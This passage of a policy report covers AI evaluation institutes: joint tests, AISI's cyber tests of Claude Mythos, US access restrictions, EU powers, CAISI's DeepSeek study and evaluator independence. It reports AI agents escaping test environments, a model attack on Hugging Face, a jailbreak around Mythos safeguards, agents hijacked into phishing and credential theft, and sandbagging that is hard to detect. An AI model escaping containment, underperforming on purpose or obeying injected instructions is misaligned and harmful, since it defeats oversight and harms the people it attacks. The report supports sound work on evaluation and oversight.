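| Japan, United States | one | one | one |
| Australia | none | two | two |
| France | none | one | two |
| South Korea | none | one | one |
| EU AI Office | none | one | none |
| Kenya | none | none | one |
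| Canada | none | none | none |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya reviewed and analysed Kiswahili responses in the second exercise and also designed tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own framework. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model, so national income alone can't explain this division of work.

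Running the model matters because settings affect the score. In the pilot, different instructions changed a result by more than nine points, and the institutes could study that only because each had run the test itself. If a Kenyan official doubted a finding about Kiswahili, Kenya's evaluators could reread the transcripts, but nothing in the public record indicates that they could change the settings and rerun the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

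They also observe that the automated judges did worst in the languages of members with the least control, but accept that the records can't show a causal link. The pattern is weaker than it first appears, because Singapore, which had the most control, reviewed the Hindi results, and in the second exercise the judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leaders. A shortage of training data would explain the poor scoring in Telugu and Kiswahili at least as well as a lack of control.

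The study has other limits, and its authors acknowledge most of them. They worked from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Their tables credit Canada with Cantonese and Farsi, for instance, but omit the Telugu analysis that Canada contributed to the second exercise. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or were content to specialise, so the authors plan to interview participants.

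### What shared tools gain and cost

A short calculation shows how much it matters when evaluators who share software, instructions and scoring guides also share mistakes.

Suppose several evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage of attacks that a model can complete, and a government averages their answers. Let *s* be the typical size of one evaluator's error (its standard deviation) and *n* the number of evaluators. Let *r* be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same one. The variance of the average is then:

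*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical error of the average. For five evaluators with *s* = 10 percentage points and independent errors, the variance is 100 / 5 = 20 and the standard error is about 4.5 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the variance is 100 × 3.4 / 5 = 68 and the standard error is about 8.2 points, so the five evaluators together are only as informative as about one and a half independent ones.

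At a correlation of 0.6 between evaluators, adding more of them barely helps. The standard error never falls below about 7.7, however many take part, while two independent evaluators would reduce it to 7.1.

Correlated evaluators also appear more reliable than they are, because shared mistakes make their answers more similar. In this example, the typical spread among the five answers is about 6.3 points instead of 10. An official who assumed independence and calculated the standard error from that spread would get 2.8 points, about a third of the true figure.

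But shared methods can also make each evaluator more accurate. If a common protocol halves the individual error from 10 points to 5, the average of five evaluators has a standard error of about 4.1 points, even if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. That is slightly better than the 4.5 points for five independent evaluators with the larger error. With these figures, sharing makes the average more accurate if it brings the individual error below about 5.4 points.

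The exercises showed benefits from both separate and shared methods. In the pilot, separate set-ups exposed the fault in Singapore's maths score, which identical software would have reproduced in all three countries. Agreeing on instructions in advance, however, removed a large source of meaningless variation. By the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office were all using a version of Cybench that the American institute had built, so any flaw in it would have affected all three. A sensible compromise is to run most tests with common tools and have at least one institute repeat a sample with its own.

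### From joint tests to recognised results

In July 2026 the Network published a best-practice document. According to AISI, it covers how to make evaluations comparable, how to adjust a test until it brings out what a model can do, and how to keep logs and find faults. Each of these had caused trouble in the joint tests. The document is guidance, so it can make methods more alike but can't oblige a government to accept anyone's results.

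Members have also published papers on questions that the Network left open. Singapore's paper covers how evaluators should test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. Other papers cover what evaluators should disclose and what an institute with few resources can do.

Limited disclosure is a weakness of the joint tests. The report on the second exercise names the two models but does not match them to their results, and the report on the third does not name its models. Anonymity may make it easier for institutes to cooperate and discuss failures frankly, but it also prevents ministries from using the findings to decide whether to buy or restrict a particular product.

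For countries with few experts, exchanging staff may help more than exchanging reports. A memorandum between Britain and Australia provides for such exchanges. Australia ran models in both of the later exercises but led neither, so time in a larger institute could give its evaluators practice designing a whole test. But visitors bring home their hosts' habits as well as their skills, which makes the two institutes' errors more alike.

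Proposals for mutual recognition go further. Each country would accept the others' test results, which would replace one-way reliance with an agreement between equals. Developers would face fewer duplicate tests, and small institutes could concentrate on languages or risks that nobody else covers.

If two countries both required a score of 80 on the reading test, the model tested in the pilot would pass on the American result and fail on the British one. An agreement would therefore need to specify the model version, instructions, computing budget and scoring, and someone would have to check that institutes followed the rules.

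Even then, countries might agree to recognise each other's measurements but not the judgements based on them. Canada could accept another institute's transcripts and still decide for itself whether copying *The Waste Land* is a violation. Governments would also have to trust institutes with national interests of their own, such as CAISI.

### Whether any member changed policy

The joint tests changed how the institutes work. After the pilot, they agreed on instructions before testing. After the second exercise, they added a second judge and kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main scoring sheet. Seah and colleagues present these changes as lessons from the earlier round. This is good evidence of influence because the documents record both the change and its cause.

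There is no comparable evidence that the joint tests changed policy. None of the reports or official summaries of the three exercises mentions a law, rule or decision that a member changed because of a joint test.

The joint tests are weak evidence on whether pooled evaluation could influence policy, since they gave governments almost nothing to act on. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the second exercise's results as showing that any system was safe or fit for release. Anyone could already download the models used in the first two exercises. This protected the institutes from the loss of access that later affected tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but it also meant that no government had a release decision to make.

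The members also had no stated disagreement for the tests to resolve. When the gap between the American and Singaporean maths scores narrowed from 6.5 points to 0.2, the two institutes reached a full shared assessment and understood why they had differed. But no policy in either country depended on how well Llama could do school maths. A better trial would test a capability that members already disagreed about, such as how much a specific model helps an inexperienced attacker.

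## Claude Mythos: what other countries learned from British tests, and how access was cut

Governments had more urgent decisions to make about the Claude Mythos series than about the models in the joint tests. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off the market because it thought the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Instead it gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other unnamed organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before models of similar ability spread.

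Most governments had to judge the danger without access to the model. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not tested the model. AISI had early access and published its results within a week of the announcement.

### What AISI found

AISI first used short hacking exercises in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

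AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had let it into the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding much from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Its scores were still rising when it reached the computing limit for each attempt.

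Three successes in ten attempts showed that the model could finish the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The findings were also soon out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. It finished the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase on the company-network attack could easily be chance. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, inferred that AISI had first reviewed an early version much less capable than the final one. A foreign ministry that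 read the April report but missed the May one would have underestimated the model.

### Who used the result

British ministers used AISI's findings on Mythos at once. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that the threat to their companies was changing. They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. They said company boards should discuss cyber risk regularly instead of leaving it to their IT teams. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already acted on AISI's findings.

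The British test is less clearly linked to the response of financial regulators. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre planned a meeting about Mythos. The article described the meeting alongside the British test but did not say the test prompted it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already summoned the heads of large American banks that week. Anthropic's own announcement may have been enough to alarm central bankers in both countries.

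Evidence that other countries used AISI's work comes mainly from British sources. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in late April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners for British work on AI security. Kendall was promoting a national institute and had reason to stress foreign demand for it, and interest in how AISI runs its tests does not show that other countries relied on its findings.

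European politicians still wanted a test of their own after the British report. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos, although they already had AISI's main conclusions. A month later CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU's AI Office needed to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself. One practical reason is that a cyber agency wants to know whether a model can break into the particular systems it protects, and AISI's test on a simulated company could not show that for a German hospital or a French power station.

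Commentators drew different conclusions from the report. Tom Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic had described, because AISI could not determine how it would perform against good defences. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought the report supported Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities. Both readings are consistent with the evidence, since Quinn was asking about attacks on well-defended networks and Willison about finding flaws. Better tests could narrow their disagreement, and AISI said it would build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

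Willison also cited a more practical point from Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model did better the more computing AISI paid for. If that continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws in their own systems than attackers spend on exploiting them. This is arguably the report's most useful lesson for a small country, but to act on it the country would need access to a capable model as well as a description of one.

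Governments disagreed less about the capability than about how to respond to it. Britain told its companies to improve their defences, and European parliamentarians wanted their own agency to have access to the model. In June the US government treated the same kind of capability as a reason to deny foreigners access to the models.

### The June directive

By then Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions on its use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees inside the United States, access to either one. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

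The stated reason was national security. In the letter, which Reuters obtained, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). According to the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had reportedly told senior officials about a way around the safeguards that gave users access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. The concern was therefore partly about the strength of the safeguards, which AISI's published April test did not measure.

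Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June for some trusted partners using Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The directive was short-lived, but it mattered to foreign evaluators because the Commerce Department had treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown pointed out that this contradicted three of the department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that authority. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. If the department's reading of the law is right, it can stop a foreign institute from testing an American model even when the institute uses the model over the internet and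 never receives a copy.

In late June the government also asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that officials had approved. This was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners who could use restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* noted.

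### September and October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations on 1 September. AISI was not among them, and this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to anyone outside the United States. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

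On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint, a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

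That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, before the model's public release on 3 September. American agencies may have finished their own review of Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. The request also may not explain the loss of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presented it as the cause, but Politico disclosed the request more than three weeks after that model came out, and Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no explanation.

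The American argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are repaired, and each additional organisation that holds it adds another place it could leak or escape from. AISI had failed to contain AI agents during a test that year. But OpenAI and Anthropic had failed in similar ways, so the incidents are a reason to make testing more secure everywhere rather than to prefer American testers.

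Britain avoided an open quarrel. A government spokesperson said that these risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would keep working with the United States and other partners. Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while others played down its likely effect.

Narayan lobbied for a reversal, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had agreed. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

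*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, at least 40 days by the time news of the reversal broke. Narayan did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received that model.

### Why voluntary access is fragile

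AISI cannot compel developers to give it access, so it depends on their goodwill, and in 2026 it also came to depend on the White House. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

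A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would give it little power over models not offered there, such as Mythos 5.1. If the US government issued another order like the one in June, a company would have to break either British or American law, or leave the British market. The developers are American, so most would probably obey the American order.

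Countries that rely on AISI share this weakness but have no say in the negotiations. Norway signed its agreement with Britain a month after access returned. If the September request had remained in force, AISI could still have taught Norwegian officials how to design and run a test, but it could have told them less about the newest American models.

Using several foreign institutes would not have protected Norway either. ENISA had no access to Mythos 5.1, and by de Zoete's account neither did anyone else outside the United States. When foreign evaluators all need the same government's permission, they are likely to lose access together. CAISI, the obvious alternative, was already under orders to stop publishing its model assessments.

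Some of AISI's work, such as its tests of open-weight models, is less vulnerable to companies cutting access, and test methods and trained staff remain useful when a company withholds its latest release. Early knowledge of the most capable closed models is the most vulnerable, and it is also what small countries are least able to produce themselves.

### The European Union's legal route

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers that Britain lacks. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules under the EU's AI Act.

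The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model itself.

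On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible later. Three months after its powers began, the Commission was still gathering information from developers, and its best-known test of a frontier model came about through negotiation.

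ENISA ran that test. In May a Commission spokesperson had said that the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office had its powers, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the talks partly concerned how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

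The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that the Commission has not said whether its new powers hastened the agreement. Those powers took effect a month before Anthropic handed the model over, so legal pressure may have helped. But Anthropic had made its first offer in late May, and the American directive caused a delay in June.

| Model | AISI (voluntary access) | ENISA (negotiated access, with legal powers in the background from August) |
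|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | tested; results published within a week | no access |
| Mythos 5 | tested | from September, for defensive use |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | no access at release; later access unclear | no access as of September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | tested before release | about a week after release |

On this record, the voluntary route was faster and reached the models earlier, partly because AISI had spent nearly three years building a technical team and relationships with developers, while the AI Office had struggled to hire. But the comparison covers only the first weeks of the EU's powers, and the AI Office may become more effective once it has ordered its first evaluation.

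Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico in April that the EU had no power over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put it on the market. However, EU guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service in the EU. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts also doubt the Act applies to accidents during testing before release, though a Commission official thinks it can if a model escapes and affects the European market. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell may therefore face fewer European obligations for it than for a weaker model on general sale.

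### What each level of access permits

Access can range from talking with the developer to fully inspecting the model. The BSI's talks with Anthropic in April gave it meaningful insight into how Mythos worked, but gave it no way to check what Anthropic said.

| Type of access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents and briefings | how the developer reached its conclusions | whether the underlying results are correct |
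| Another institute's published results | what the model did in one set-up | what it would do with other settings or targets |
| Black-box access with normal safeguards | what users can get from the product | what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards |
| Black-box access with relaxed safeguards | more of the model's underlying ability | whether the model is performing below its ability |
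| White-box access | some evidence of why the model behaves as it does | how people will use it, and how it will behave in new situations |

Test results depend on which version of a model is tested. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same model underneath, but an evaluator who tested only Fable 5 might find that it refused to help with an attack and conclude that its safeguards worked. That would be little evidence of what Mythos 5 could do. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing, which makes ENISA's results harder to compare with AISI's. ENISA's access is also for defensive use only. Read strictly, this would let it search European systems for flaws but not measure how well the model carries out an attack.

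At every level, a successful attack is more informative than a failed one. One success proves that the model can carry out that attack in that setting. If the model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, which is about 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. Even a low rate can be dangerous, because an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An evaluator with a few days of access may therefore be able to confirm a danger but can rarely rule one out.

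Sandbagging is hard to detect from a model's outputs alone. Evaluators with white-box access have more ways to find it, because they can examine the model's internal activity or retrain a copy to stop it refusing, though current methods are imperfect. An official in a third country should therefore ask what access the evaluator had before relying on a reassuring result.

If testers find a serious flaw before a model is released, they can ask the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. After release, they can still warn the public and help defenders prepare. A late test may therefore be very useful to a country that wants to protect its own hospitals and banks, provided it comes before criminals get a comparable model.

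### Britain as an "honest broker"

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made AISI central to British diplomacy just as the institute's access came into question. At the United Nations in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

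Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is uniquely suited to the role, especially on highly technical subjects, because of its skill and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, adds that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest and that London is some distance from Silicon Valley.

AISI has no product to sell, but the British government has commercial interests in AI. In April officials hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain, and the mayor of London invited it to consider moving there. The government has estimated that British companies that test and certify AI could earn nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Onwurah also complained in her letter that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, and called this a clear conflict of interest.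 ARIA does not run AISI's tests, and none of this shows that AISI altered a result. A sceptic could still suspect bias because the April evaluation supported Anthropic's account of its own product, but AISI was frank about what it had not shown, which counts against that suspicion.

A broker also needs information that neither side can cut off, but AISI depends on the United States for early access to the leading American models. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the White House would put it in a difficult position. Other governments might reasonably wonder whether it had left anything out, even if it hadn't.

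Burnham continued with the plan, and on 30 November the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs next year, to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 that would include oversight by independent experts, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Trump had already written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. American agencies see the leading American models at least as early as AISI does, so a lack of test results probably doesn't explain why the two leaders disagree.

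## Evaluators with a stake: American tests of DeepSeek and company-funded testing

CAISI depends on American developers for early access to their models, but it can test many Chinese models without asking because their developers publish them for download. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

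The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

The gap was wider on security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models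 did.

### An American judge of a Chinese product

The obvious objection is that a US agency was judging a competitor's product. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) told readers in Hong Kong that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

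A sceptic can also question what CAISI chose to test and announce. It counted one government's narratives, and NIST's summary includes no equivalent count for American official claims. The summary gives the hijacking result as a ratio without the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. The cost comparison shows only that one American model was cheaper to use than V3.1. None of these objections shows that a figure is wrong.

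CAISI's defenders can point out that its work is unusually easy to check, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek models and rerun the public benchmarks. The private benchmarks are harder to verify, but publishing them would let developers train models on the questions.

The jailbreaking gap is also too large for lenient scoring to explain. In the Network's second exercise, the automated judge missed half of the harmful answers in one Japanese set. If CAISI had missed the same share of the American models' harmful answers and none of DeepSeek's, the American figure would rise from 8% to 16%, still far below DeepSeek's 94%. A different jailbreaking technique might have produced a smaller gap, and another laboratory could test this by trying several.

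Britain's AISI, like CAISI, found that Chinese models were behind. But it estimated the lag on cyber tasks at months rather than years, whereas Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". AISI also works closely with CAISI, including on an assessment of Kimi K3, and needs American companies' cooperation for much of its other work. Agreement from an institute without those ties would be more likely to persuade doubtful readers in Beijing, or in countries that buy from both the United States and China.

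A government could accept every figure and still reject Lutnick's conclusion, because American models are also foreign to every country but the United States. A ministry in Oslo or Nairobi might prefer a less secure model that it can run on its own computers, with its own safeguards, to a more secure one that it could lose access to overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and for evaluation methods that meet the highest scientific standard. It added that the members' preliminary consensus on automated tests reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Other members have national interests too, and stating them openly is better than hiding them. CAISI's two aims conflict only when good measurement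 would make an American company look bad or a Chinese one look good, but that is when other members most need to trust CAISI.

CAISI has a much closer relationship with American developers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government and tests American models under voluntary agreements. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to submit models to both CAISI and AISI, and Microsoft also agreed to help improve adversarial testing methods. CAISI had no reason to please DeepSeek, which could not withhold its published models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can withhold theirs. A reader might therefore suspect CAISI of being too hard on Chinese models and too soft on American ones, for unrelated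 reasons.

### Who pays private evaluators

Small organisations outside government, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do much of the frontier testing. Most of these evaluators are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR took no payment for its work when OpenAI asked for outside help investigating its models' attack on Hugging Face.

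Even with donations, METR is not fully independent of the companies, because it still needs their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported METR's disclosure that working with unreleased models and using the companies' products for free give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". An evaluator that offends a developer may lose the access it needs for its next report.

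In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access like that of employees. Anthropic pays for the work. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR noted that neither company's press release had addressed this relationship. Anthropic defended the payment on grounds of urgency and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture therefore has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy, though any effect on its findings is so far only suspected.

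Companies also support evaluators by giving them computing credits, which matters more in countries with little money for research. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages from the research community Masakhane. The Uhura team used free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's Claude, and several of the benchmark's co-authors worked for OpenAI. Adan and colleagues report no sign that these ties changed the results, and the team published independently, but it could not continue without renewed credits. None of the commercial credit programmes they studied renews access automatically or discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

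Some critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias, toward exaggerating the risk. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Norwegian critics could make the same complaint about Langsikt's funding. Such donors give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate the risk, while needing access from companies gives it a reason to play the risk down. Knowing about both reasons does not show which is stronger.

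### Who controls time and wording

A company can limit an evaluation by restricting the time for testing, without altering the conclusions. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Since short tests can rarely rule out a danger, the time limit favours the developer whatever the evaluator's motives.

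The evaluators' best-documented concession to a developer came when METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, reported on the Hugging Face attack. The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI removed nonpublic information from it. They had planned two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

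METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their admission shows that dependence on access affected a published report, but not that its conclusions were wrong.

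*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review starts, so that a developer cannot restrict access later if the findings are uncomfortable. Such an agreement might have saved METR and Redwood a visit, but it would not have removed their concern about future invitations.

### The letter and the companies' replies

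On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published a letter asking every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". More than 100 people who work on AI signed at first, and the number later passed 200. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, many academics, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing as individuals. Some signatories therefore worked for organisations that could gain work if the developers agreed.

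According to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would control their reports, and developers could remove sensitive material only through a process with a time limit. The letter also asked for the same access as highly privileged employees, several evaluators at each company, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unfavorable report.

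These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator a fixed fee, so Anthropic's direct funding of Faculty could meet them. But Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools appears to break the rule against other significant business.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic had reportedly changed its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

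Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. That rule would apply to any new evaluator from a country that is only now building an institute. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

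Neither company gave the BBC a date for bringing in the evaluators, according to the Albanian news site Mesazhi. The accord that Trump and the main American developers signed in late September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

A separate dispute concerned evaluators' access to company staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators may learn less from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

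### The AEF-1 standard

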